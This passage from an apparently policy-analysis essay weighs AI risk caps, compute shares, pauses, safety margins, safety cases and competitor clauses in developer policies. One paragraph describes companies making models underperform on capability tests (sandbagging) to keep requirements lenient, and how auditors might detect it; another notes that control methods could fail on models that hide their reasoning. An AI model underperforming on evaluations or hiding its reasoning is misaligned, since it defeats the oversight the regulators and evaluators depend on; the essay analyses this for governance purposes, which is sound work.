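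A small change in the original guesses is enough to make the two promises incompatible. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that a risk cap would reduce the chance of a takeover to 60% instead of 40%, refitting Gan's model with the same ceiling would give a minimum time of about 31.5 months, just over the 30 allowed. Few people could say with confidence which of the two guesses is closer to the truth.

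Gan repeats the calculation with chances of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%. These are nearer to the figures from some other forecasters and from surveys of AI researchers. The result is still 0.57, because the ceiling falls along with the danger. At 25%, for example, Gan's ceiling is about 0.3% a month per company instead of 1.6%. If the regulator kept the 1.6%, the ceiling would be much easier to meet but would protect people much less.

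### Learning first, then catching up

A minimum time doesn't prove that a workable plan exists, so Gan constructs one. For the first 12 months, the developer stops advancing and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

The second phase needs a smaller share of the developer's compute because that compute quadruples during the year of waiting. Work that would have taken 50% of it now takes 12.5%. The other 87.5% can go to safety research while development continues at its normal speed. In this version, customers get nothing until month 30.

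The final model needs more protection than in the minimum-time calculation, because the developer is still advancing at full speed when it arrives. In the scenario, the step hazard at that point equals the state hazard. The total is therefore twice as high, and S has to reach 4.05 + 0.69 = 4.74. When safety research is 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the plan only just succeeds:

- S gained in the first 12 months: 1.96
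- S gained in the next 18 months: 2.78
- Total: 4.74

The plan meets both limits at any productivity above 0.69. No plan can meet them below 0.57, and it is unknown whether any can between the two values. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%. At the assumed productivity, it is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed.

How much room there is between failure and success depends on what happens to safety knowledge as models improve.

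| Assumption | No plan works below | Learning first works from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Better models triple the productivity of safety research | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of safety knowledge loses its value by the end | 0.49 | 1.07 |

In the last row, learning first fails even if safety research is as productive as assumed. This case is the most worrying because methods for controlling today's models might easily fail on models that reason differently or hide their reasoning.

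The plan also conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view of when to slow down. The group would rather save most of the delay for the later stages, when the risk is highest and more capable AI can help with safety research. It criticises fixed compute shares partly because they add most of their extra time early on. Gan's model gives a way to compare the two timings. The value of one month's pause is the later hazard it removes, minus the hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start, with safety research at its usual share, this is

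0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

where 1.386 is all the hazard that lies ahead at full speed. Later in the period, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the current model is itself more dangerous. By month 16, the value of another month is negative.

Gan does find a case for waiting. If better models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to begin a year-long pause is after about nine months. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. That gain is modest, and a government that plans to act in nine months may back out or misjudge the date. But the factor of three is only an illustration. If AI could make safety research ten or a hundred times as productive, the case for a late pause, which the AI Futures Project prefers, would be much stronger.

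### Fixed dates or fixed risk

A rule that fixes compute shares sets the pace of development but leaves the amount of risk uncertain. A risk ceiling limits the hazard each month but leaves the pace uncertain, because the developer has to take as long as staying under the ceiling requires. Economists face the same choice with pollution, where a tax fixes the price of a tonne of emissions but not the quantity, and a quota fixes the quantity but not the price.

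Under fixed shares, the dates don't depend on safety research, because progress towards more capable models depends only on the compute that developers use for it. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of its compute. Cutting the share from 50% to 5%, as the AI Futures Project's minimums would, makes research about √10 ≈ 3.2 times slower at any given stage. By Gan's formula, development would then finish about 15 months later, which is longer than the one-year delay that the group thinks the United States can accept. But the group expects the published safety research to advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, and with an effective share of 10%, the delay is about 10 months.

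To compare the rules fairly, Gan adjusts each one to cause exactly a year of delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. The minimum shares then leave 7.7% for research on more capable models and 25% for safety. Under the ceiling, the developer works at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the spare research compute to safety.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay with fixed shares | Total risk with fixed shares | Delay with ceiling | Total risk with ceiling |
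| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The total risk at full speed is 75% in every row because Gan adjusts how dangerous the models are each time. If the models' danger stays fixed instead, the ceiling looks better at half productivity, where it lowers the risk from 94% to 88%, but the delay is then nearly 33 months.

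The ceiling on monthly risk leads to more risk than fixed compute shares because it gives the developer no early reason to invest more in safety research. With fixed shares, the developer puts a quarter of its compute into safety research from the first day. Under the ceiling, it doesn't need to change anything until month 13, when the hazard first reaches the limit. By then it has learned little, so it has to move slowly and spends many months with dangerous models at the highest hazard the rule allows. This fits the AI Futures Project's own worry that a cap on near-term risk won't encourage long-term research.

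A developer that planned ahead would do much better under the same monthly risk cap, as the learn-first plan shows. A monthly cap therefore works poorly unless something else makes companies prepare for it. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research could do that. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a minimum of 5–20% soon, and regulators could keep it in force after a risk cap began.

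### When slowing down adds risk

If safety research achieves nothing, extra time brings no protection, and a slower pace can make things worse. Suppose that the models in use create a state hazard of 1% a month, and that getting to the final model takes three steps with a step hazard of 5% each. (These numbers are invented.)

- Over 10 months: 10 × 1% + 3 × 5% = 0.25, or a 22% chance of catastrophe
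- Over 20 months: 20 × 1% + 3 × 5% = 0.35, or a 30% chance

The slower developer takes the same steps and spends twice as long with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, if safety research has no effect, the minimum shares raise the total risk from 75% to about 80%. The rule about older models raises it to about 92%, because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. But Gan needs a 21-month lag to produce a year's delay, so the nine-month lag in the AI Futures Project's example would add less risk.

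This is a serious objection to slowing down for its own sake, but the minimum shares increase the risk only when safety research is almost worthless. Even if that research is a quarter as productive as assumed, they reduce the risk from 75% to 60%. The model also leaves out other ways to use the time, such as improving security against theft or strengthening public institutions. The objection is stronger against slowing down late, when each month with the current model is dangerous and little time remains for new knowledge to help.

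A complete pause has a different effect because compute keeps growing while the developer waits. When research resumes, the developer has more chips than it would have had at the same stage without the pause, so it can move faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final model by only about five months if the developer then returns to its usual 50% share.

In this risk model, catching up after a pause can reduce the total risk even if nobody learns anything during the pause. Waiting a year with the relatively harmless first AI model adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but moving faster through the later, more dangerous stages removes 0.201, so the total risk falls by nearly five percentage points. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the total risk, because the AI model in use by then is dangerous enough that waiting adds more hazard than catching up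 removes.

This result depends on a step being equally dangerous at any speed, which is hard to believe when progress is very fast. A company that goes through three generations of models in a month has less time to test each one, notice warning signs and change course. If faster steps are more dangerous, catching up could cancel the benefit of the pause or even outweigh it. The AI Futures Project has the same fear about international agreements, which could leave large amounts of compute unused for years. If such an agreement collapsed, developers could use all of that compute for research at once. The learn-first plan avoids this problem by repeating the original pace and using the extra compute for safety, but a regulator would have to enforce that after the pause ended.

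### How much a monthly ceiling guarantees

A monthly ceiling says surprisingly little about the total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative hazard would be

0.0492 × 30 = 1.48

which is a 77% chance of catastrophe. The full-speed scenario has a 75% chance. All that the ceiling and deadline guarantee together, then, is a total risk slightly higher than the one they are supposed to reduce.

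Total risk under a monthly limit depends on how the developer complies. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the total risk is 2% for a developer that learns first and uses all its spare compute for safety, and 65% for one that waits until it reaches the limit. Both obey the same limit and finish a year late, but the first stays far below the limit for most of the period, while the second spends much of it at the limit.

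A regulator could limit total risk directly with a cumulative budget. For a total risk of 40%, the three companies would share a hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 each, for the whole period. A company could use its share quickly or slowly, but any risk it took in one month would leave less for later, so it would have a reason to invest in safety early. Gan mentions this alternative and points out that the deadline would constrain it in the same way.

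A risk budget would be hard to enforce as it ran out. A company that had used up its budget couldn't comply by halting research alone, because state hazard continues as long as its models are running. It would have to withdraw its most capable models from customers and its own staff, based on the assessors' estimates.

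## When a limit may be relaxed

A company that had to withdraw its best models because of an assessor's estimate would argue that the limit was too strict. Sometimes it would be right, because regulators and developers set caps using what they know at the time, and later evidence may show that a cap was too cautious. The usual reasons for raising a cap affect different parts of the formula limit = critical level ÷ margin factor.

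| Reason for raising the cap | Effect on the formula |
| --- | --- |
| Better measurement | The margin factor shrinks |
| Better safeguards | The critical level rises |
| Experience | The estimate of the critical level changes |
| A rival's progress | None |

Better measurement, better safeguards and experience are all relevant to whether a higher cap would still meet the safety criterion. A rival's progress can cause a company or country that waits to lose customers, influence or security, but it doesn't make anyone's model safer, so raising a cap for this reason means accepting a weaker safety criterion. That could still be the right decision, but whoever makes it should defend it as a decision to take more risk.

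Experience can also justify lowering a cap, and better training methods call for a lower compute cap even if nothing else changes.

### A more accurate meter

US nuclear regulation has a good example of a margin that shrank for the right reason. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required operators to analyse certain cooling accidents as if the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, with the extra 2% covering error in measuring that power.

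In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules to let a plant use a smaller allowance for measurement error, and apply to run at higher power, if it could show that its instruments were more accurate. Operators calculate a reactor's power largely from the flow of feedwater, which the reactor's heat turns into steam, and newer ultrasonic meters can measure that flow more precisely.

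Suppose a plant has a licence for 1,000 megawatts of heat, so its accident analysis assumes 1,020. It installs instruments that are accurate to within 0.6%. The highest power that fits the same analysis is

1,020 ÷ 1.006 = 1,014 megawatts

The plant gains 1.4%, and its true power should still never exceed the 1,020 megawatts in the analysis. The rule also limits the gain, because the analysis must assume at least full licensed power even if the plant's instruments are perfect. The NRC says such increases are less than 2%.

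The same reasoning applies to the invented AI developer with a margin factor of 60. Its typical errors multiplied to 15, and uncertainty about four of them added two doublings. Suppose better tests remove the uncertainty about test error and the elicitation gap. The other two errors still add

√(1² + 1²) = 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.7

The margin factor falls to about 15 × 2.7 = 40, and the cap rises from 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^25. The developer has dealt with half of the uncertain errors but can raise its cap by only about 50%, because it knows no more than before about weak safeguards or later improvements.

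AI developers also face a complication that the nuclear plants mostly avoid. A more accurate meter may show that a reactor's power is slightly higher or lower than the operator thought. A better test of an AI model usually reveals abilities that the old test missed, so the model may be closer to the critical level than the developer thought. The developer can then have less room to increase the model's capability even though the margin has shrunk.

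### Better safeguards and the case for continuing

A safeguard raises the critical level less when risk grows faster with capability. Suppose a new filter stops nine out of ten attempts at misuse. If ten times the effective compute brings ten times the risk, the critical level rises tenfold. If the same increase in compute brings a hundred times the risk, the critical level rises only 3.2-fold.

The higher cap is justified only while the filter works. If users find a way around it, the critical level falls back at once, but the more capable model is already in use. A developer that relies on safeguards to raise a cap therefore needs a way to withdraw the model quickly. OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards when it released GPT-6 Astra, and it can still restrict access because it kept the weights.

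A safety case is a natural way to argue for such an increase. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its use to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about AI development, including training.

OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would make this kind of argument a condition for starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the company had begun to put these guidelines into practice internally:

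- The training team explains how it will train the model to behave well, confine it and monitor it.
- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
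- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company has a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

Under a capability threshold, the usual approach, training continues until a test reveals a problem. OpenAI's proposal would instead stop training until the training team has made a case for continuing, so each approval would work like a small increase in a cap.

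The hardest part for the team is arguing about a model that doesn't exist yet. It can test earlier versions and try to break the system that confines them, but the finished model may have abilities they lacked. OpenAI accepts that this makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It hasn't published the level of risk or confidence that a case must meet, so a veto depends on what each reviewer considers safe enough.

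Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, although a training run's leaders are accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The board's safety committee can see the documents, and auditors should get enough access to check them, which could expose a careless argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its safety reviews between stages, and it acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases.

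### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Experience with a model is hard to use as a reason for raising a cap, because the company that trained the model knows far more about it than a regulator does and benefits from reporting good news. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) uses an economic model to work out what a regulator should do in this position.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A developer chooses how far to take it, for example how many operations to use in training, and can't undo progress. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the chance that the technology is beneficial. The developer may learn more along the way, but the regulator sees only how far the developer has gone. The regulator doesn't know what kind of evidence the developer might find, so it looks for the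 rule with the best worst-case result.

An invented example shows how this works. If the technology is beneficial, taking it to level L is worth 8L to the developer and also 8L in the regulator's view. If it is harmful, the developer loses L², but the regulator counts a loss of 3L² because other people suffer most of the damage. With a 50% chance of each, the expected payoffs are

- Developer: 4L − 0.5L², which is highest at L = 4
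- Regulator: 4L − 1.5L², which is highest at L = 1.3

Their preferred stopping points change as the chance that the technology is beneficial changes.

| Chance that the technology is beneficial | Developer would stop at | Regulator would stop at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.3 |
| 55% | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 36 | 12 |

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed fee combined with a hard quota gives the regulator the best guarantee. The developer pays the fee once and can then develop freely up to the quota. The quota is the level that maximizes the sum of the two payoffs under the starting estimate. In the example, the sum is 8L − 2L², so the quota is L = 2. The fee is 6, which is all the developer would expect to gain by developing to that level.

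If the developer learns early on that the chance is only 20%, it voluntarily stops at 1, as the regulator wants. If it puts the chance at 55%, it would like to continue to 4.9, but the quota stops it at 2. At 90%, the developer and the regulator would both like to go much further than the quota allows. The regulator can't make an exception for that case, because a developer at 55% would claim to be at 90%.

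No other rule gives the regulator a better guarantee than this quota. The quota's worst case is that the developer learns nothing, and no rule can do better in that case. If the developer does learn something, the regulator's expected result under the quota stays the same or improves, because the developer stops early only after bad news, when the regulator would want it to stop too.

Without a quota, the worst case is much worse. Each time the developer looks for signs of disaster and finds none, it becomes just optimistic enough to continue, even though the regulator would have stopped long before. If the technology is harmful, the loss can grow without limit as development continues. A tax proportional to development doesn't prevent this, but one that rises steeply enough can. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. An AI company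 that has trained five models without a catastrophe could easily become optimistic enough to train a sixth.

If the regulator also learns, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive quota, which changes with the regulator's own estimate. In the example, if the regulator expects to learn nothing more, the quota rises from 2 to 3 when the regulator's estimate rises from 50% to 60%, and falls to 1.3 when the estimate falls to 40%. If the regulator expects to learn more, it weighs the value of the new information against the risk of getting it.

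The developer's confidence has no effect on an adaptive quota until the regulator has a reason to share it. This is a strong argument for giving outside evaluators access to unfinished models and training records, because they can turn the developer's private knowledge into evidence the regulator can use. A developer with favorable safety findings therefore has a reason to grant this access.

The result depends on several assumptions:

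- The regulator can put a probability on the technology being beneficial. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves cite forecasts of extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100.
- At any given estimate, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does.
- The regulator can measure the level of development and enforce the quota.
- There is only one developer, so nobody gains from its restraint.
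- The technology is harmful or beneficial from the start, and no amount of safety research can change that.

Under the last assumption, the model covers experience but not better safeguards. The assumption about the regulator's knowledge can be partly relaxed, because a fixed fee with a hard quota is still the best rule when the regulator is unsure how much the developer stands to gain.

The quota in the model is also not a safety margin. In the example, the regulator would rather stop at 1.3, but it sets the quota at 2 because it collects the fee and so counts the developer's profit as a benefit. A regulator that cares much more about harm than revenue should set a lower quota. If it gives each unit of revenue a tenth of the weight, the quota falls to 1.4.

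### Rising by schedule or by vote

A compute cap could also rise by a small amount every day on a fixed schedule. Developers would know years in advance what they may train, and nobody could gain by lobbying for an early increase. A gradual rise also avoids the dangerous jump that could come at the end of a pause, when developers could use all the compute they had accumulated.

The difficulty is that the date says nothing about safety. By Koh and Sanguanmoo's reasoning, a quota should move when the regulator learns something, and a schedule raises it even if the regulator has learned nothing. Better training methods make this worse. A cap that rises by 0.1% a day grows 1.44-fold in a year. If methods improve threefold in the same year, effective compute under the cap grows

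1.44 × 3 = 4.3-fold

and a tenfold margin is gone in about 19 months. To keep effective compute constant, the cap would have to fall by about 0.3% a day.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule about older models implicitly sets a schedule for relaxing a limit. If a company trains a model in January that is good at sabotaging research, the rule lets the company use it in October. The delay gives researchers time to look for problems, but the company may use the model regardless of what they find, even if no one has learned to detect the sabotage.

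The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead lets a treaty body raise or lower the compute limit. The body can respond to evidence, but governments may disagree about what the evidence shows. A deadlock over raising the limit delays some useful models. If methods improve threefold a year, a six-month deadlock over lowering it allows effective compute to grow by a factor of 1.7.

It therefore makes sense to make the limit easier to lower than to raise. Technical staff could lower it immediately and let governments review the decision afterwards, while raising it would require the support of a large majority of independent experts and the consent of every major party. A schedule could still cap how fast the limit rises, with each increase depending on a new review.

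A limit can also change automatically in response to measurements. The AI Futures Project wants the government to track AI capabilities and use the results to adjust the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. This would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, since low scores would keep the requirements lenient. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the companies' research for signs that they trained models to underperform.

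### When a rival moves ahead

If a competitor releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, a careful company has two arguments for relaxing its own limits. One is that its restraint now prevents less harm, because criminals can use the competitor's model instead. The other is that if it waits, it will fall behind and leave less careful companies in the lead. OpenAI makes the first argument in its policy, and Anthropic has made the second.

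OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its reason is that such a release could raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. In the policy itself, OpenAI sets these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
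- It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when the policy came out. One worry is a race to the bottom, which OpenAI included the last condition to avoid. The condition helps because, if two companies follow the rule, only the more careful one may relax its limits, and it must remain the more careful one, so they can't take turns undercutting each other. But a third company that ignores safety can still lead both to relax their limits until they are only slightly more careful than it is.

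The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. In a hypothetical case, a competitor's model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and OpenAI's model adds 0.02 percentage points with its usual safeguards or 0.1 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards makes OpenAI's own contribution five times larger, but OpenAI could reasonably say that the increase of 0.08 points isn't meaningful because it is small compared with 1%. If ten companies reason the same way, together they add 0.8 points and nearly double the original risk. Any further increase also becomes easier to call small as the competitor's model becomes more dangerous.

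Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI doesn't explicitly attach the four conditions to that judgement, so a rival's carelessness could lower the standard without a public announcement.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was writing a new version of its policy. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published it, so the competitor clause still appears to be in force.

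Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

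Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause by one company doesn't stop the others, and a company that no longer has an advanced model can't study how such models fail. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close behind. The publication Transformer ran a headline announcing "the end of voluntary pauses". The argument also assumes that Anthropic is safer than whoever would replace it, which each of its competitors can also believe about itself.

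Requiring a company to pause only if it has a significant lead has another weakness. If the two leading companies are only a month apart, neither has to stop, even if both would gladly stop together. A promise to pause whenever specified competitors also pause would fit Anthropic's reasoning better. It would protect Anthropic from being left behind and give the others a reason to make the same promise.

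In July, Anthropic replaced the February version with the current one, which relies on regular Risk Reports. Anthropic's six-week delay of new models showed that a company without a firm pledge may still choose to wait, but outsiders can't count on it.

The AI Futures Project applies the argument about rivals to countries. The United States could relax its risk cap if China accelerated, but it could also respond in kind if China adopted similar rules. The group estimates that the United States leads China in capability by about four to eight months. It thinks the United States could slow down for longer than that without losing its lead, because China gets much of its progress from American models and methods.

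A limit that loosens when a rival advances but never tightens tends to rise over time. Tightening it when the rival shows restraint gives the rival a reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could similarly each lower their risk a little in response to the others, once they all trust the same risk assessments. It calls this arrangement very fragile, since any company could leave and restart the race. Countries would face the same problem, and an official who overestimated China's progress could relax a cap unnecessarily.

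### Telling justified relaxation from drift

A limit can also rise through a series of exceptions that each look reasonable. Suppose a developer starts with a sixfold margin and raises its cap by 20% five times. The cap is then about 1.2^5 = 2.5 times its original value, and the margin has fallen to about 2.4, although nobody proposed cutting it by more than half. Developers can guard against this by comparing each new cap with the critical level instead of with the previous cap.

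Outsiders often can't calculate the safety margin, but they can still ask whether the condition for relaxing a limit was written down before anyone wanted to relax it. They can also ask who judged whether the condition was met, and whether the change can be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake.

| Change | Written beforehand? | Who judges? | Reversible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher power at a US nuclear plant | Yes, under the 2000 rule | The regulator | Yes, by reducing power |
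| Compute cap that rises daily | Yes, but the condition is only a date | Nobody | Only for future training runs |
| OpenAI's approval of a training run | Partly, since the required strength of evidence is unclear | OpenAI's leaders | The run can stop, but leaked weights can't be recovered |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | Yes | OpenAI | Only while OpenAI controls access to the model |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | No, Anthropic rewrote the policy | Anthropic | Anthropic could restore the pledge, but not undo training in the meantime |

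The nuclear plants do best on all three questions. Their operators had to prove a specific fact about their instruments to someone who didn't profit from the result, and they could reduce the reactor's power if the instruments turned out to be faulty.

A company may be right to relax a limit for a reason it didn't write down in advance, because people learn things that nobody anticipated and a policy that can never change will eventually be a bad one. But when a company rewrites its own limit just as the limit starts to constrain it, outsiders have good reason to ask for stronger evidence. A delay between announcing a new rule and using it is a useful precaution, because it keeps the company from writing an exception for a model it is about to release.

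Whether a relaxation can be reversed matters most when the evidence for it is weak. A developer that is only fairly confident could first let a few of its own staff use a more capable model in an isolated environment, then vetted customers, and then the public. It can withdraw access at any of these stages, although it can't undo harm already done. It should publish the weights last, if at all, because it can't recall them.

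## What caps cost in forgone capability

While a developer spends months trying out a model on its own staff, nobody else can use it. The delay keeps the model from a few criminals, but most of the people who have to wait are not criminals.

How much users lose under a cap depends on what would have happened without it. A hospital might get a better diagnostic model a year late. It might get slower service from its current model because the developer moved compute to safety research. Or it might never get the better model because the cap never rises far enough. The first loss is measured in months, the second as a share of service, and the third in abilities that nobody builds.

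A cap's safety margin may account for only part of the capability the cap forgoes. Suppose the critical level is 10^27 FLOP, the cap is 10^26, and developers would go to 10^28 without a rule. The cap reduces compute by a factor of 100, but the margin accounts for only a factor of ten. The other factor of ten lies above the critical level and would fail the safety criterion, so a regulator who insists on that criterion would rule it out even without a margin.

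### Converting a margin into months

If developers would otherwise increase the capped quantity g-fold each year, a margin factor of m delays them by

delay in years = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a sixfold margin, like Anthropic's old buffer, delays a developer by ln(6) ÷ ln(5) = 1.11 years, or about 13 months. If training methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the delay falls to about 8 months.

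| Margin factor | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at fifteenfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 60 | 31 months | 18 months |
| 240 | 41 months | 24 months |

Fivefold growth is an assumption. Gan cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is fourfold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin means a delay of between 15 and 16 months.

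A margin delays developers less when progress is fast, but it also gains less time, since they would make the same progress sooner. The formula can also convert a delay into a margin. At fifteenfold annual growth, Anthropic's six-week delay of its new models was equivalent to a margin factor of only about 1.4.

All these figures assume that the cap rises with the frontier, so that developers always have, for example, a sixth of the compute they would otherwise use. That could happen if safeguards improved as fast as models did. Under a fixed cap, the gap keeps growing, and developers never reach abilities that need more compute than the cap allows. If uncapped compute grows fivefold a year, a sixfold gap becomes 30-fold after one year and 150-fold after two, and the delay lengthens by a year every year.

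### How far 10^24 FLOP is below the frontier

MIRI's draft treaty sets a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, although the treaty body could change it. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took a few times as much compute as the cap allows, and MIRI describes them as near the frontier rather than at it. A developer who just passes California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times the compute the treaty would allow.

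Cutting training compute by 99% would reduce capability by a smaller proportion. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a factor of 100 is 1.7 years of progress, so a new model trained at the cap with today's methods would have about as much effective compute as a leading model from that long ago. Developers could recover part of the difference by using more compute when they run the model. The treaty would also leave most existing models in use, so at first people would lose only the prospect of better ones.

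The loss would grow much larger over time. The treaty bans research into better training methods, so new models would stay at roughly the same level, whereas without the treaty they would have kept improving. After five years, the hundredfold ratio would greatly understate the loss. MIRI accepts that setting the threshold too low would waste a great deal of value, but considers setting it too high very dangerous.

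### Services that customers lose

Delay is a poor measure of cost when developers also take compute away from customers. Gan therefore measures the value of AI services directly, in the same model that compared risk ceilings with fixed compute shares. The monthly value is proportional to

√(model quality × compute that serves customers)

Because of the square root, customers gain less from each extra unit than from the one before. At full speed, development takes 18 months and raises quality tenfold.

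The cautious plan, the learn-first plan described earlier, starts with a year of pure safety research and leaves customers with nothing for 30 months. Gan also looks for the plan of this type that gives up the least while staying under the risk ceiling and meeting the deadline, if safety research is as productive as the model assumes. That plan has only 7.5 months of pure safety research, after which 21% of compute goes to more capable models, 40% to safety and 39% to customers.

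| | Cautious plan | Cheapest plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services lost over two years | 100% | 52% |
| Services lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Lowest productivity at which the plan works, relative to the assumed value | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | 8% | 8% |
| Risk of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | 2% | 8% |

The five-year losses are small because most of the value comes late, when models are better and compute is plentiful. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as two years. A company that needs revenue next year would care more about the two-year figures.

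Both plans leave an 8% risk, compared with 75% at full speed, but each 8% is the risk at the lowest safety-research productivity that plan can tolerate. If safety research turned out to be only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the hazard under the plan that gives up fewer services would exceed the limit, reaching more than four times that level by the end. The other plan gives up an additional 9% of five-year services to protect against weak safety research.

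Gan doesn't reduce the value of services to allow for the chance that a catastrophe ends them. That adjustment reverses the comparison if full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Full speed then delivers about 25% of its promised five-year services on average, while the cautious plan delivers about 80% (92% × 87%). If the risk at full speed were only 5%, full speed would deliver about 95% and the cautious plan at most 87%. Someone who counted only services would then reject the cautious plan, although a catastrophe would be much worse than losing five years of AI services.

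### Whether customers or research should give up compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers immediately reduces their service but doesn't change when new models arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those models, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs exposure to the models already in use.

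Slowing capability research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when development finishes. If customers can use all that compute immediately, they lose less by giving up some compute now than by waiting longer. If they can't, the delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up some compute too. In Gan's main scenario, taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research when the customer share after development finishes is above 63.5%.

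Whether a company should take compute from research depends on how much it already spends there. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so halving research's share delays the end of an 18-month development period by only 4.1 months. The larger the share, the less delay each percentage point removed causes. Gan finds that once research's share passes about 64%, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from elsewhere in every case. Gan also cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If most of that was capability research, the company should take the compute from research.

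Gan also calculates how much a limited loss of customer services could reduce the risk of catastrophe. If customers may lose 11.5% of the services they would get during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, the safety share of compute can rise from 5% to 14.8% at a constant rate, while the customer share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Using more of the safety compute early works better, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger and customer compute becomes more valuable as models improve. With that timing, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger at full speed is lower. Rules that also slow capability research lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

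That sacrifice is only 0.37% of five-year services. The learn-first plan with the smallest sacrifice gives up about eleven times as much and reduces the risk to 8%. In this scenario, the first large reduction in risk requires very little sacrifice, and a government that rejects the whole plan could still adopt that part. These figures depend on the guesses behind the scenario.

### Deaths and illness during a delay

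Some losses during a delay are permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

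(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, whereas a safety margin only delays the launch. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often best. The optimal delay is usually a few years at most, and is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. When the initial risk is low, he generally finds that launching immediately is best.

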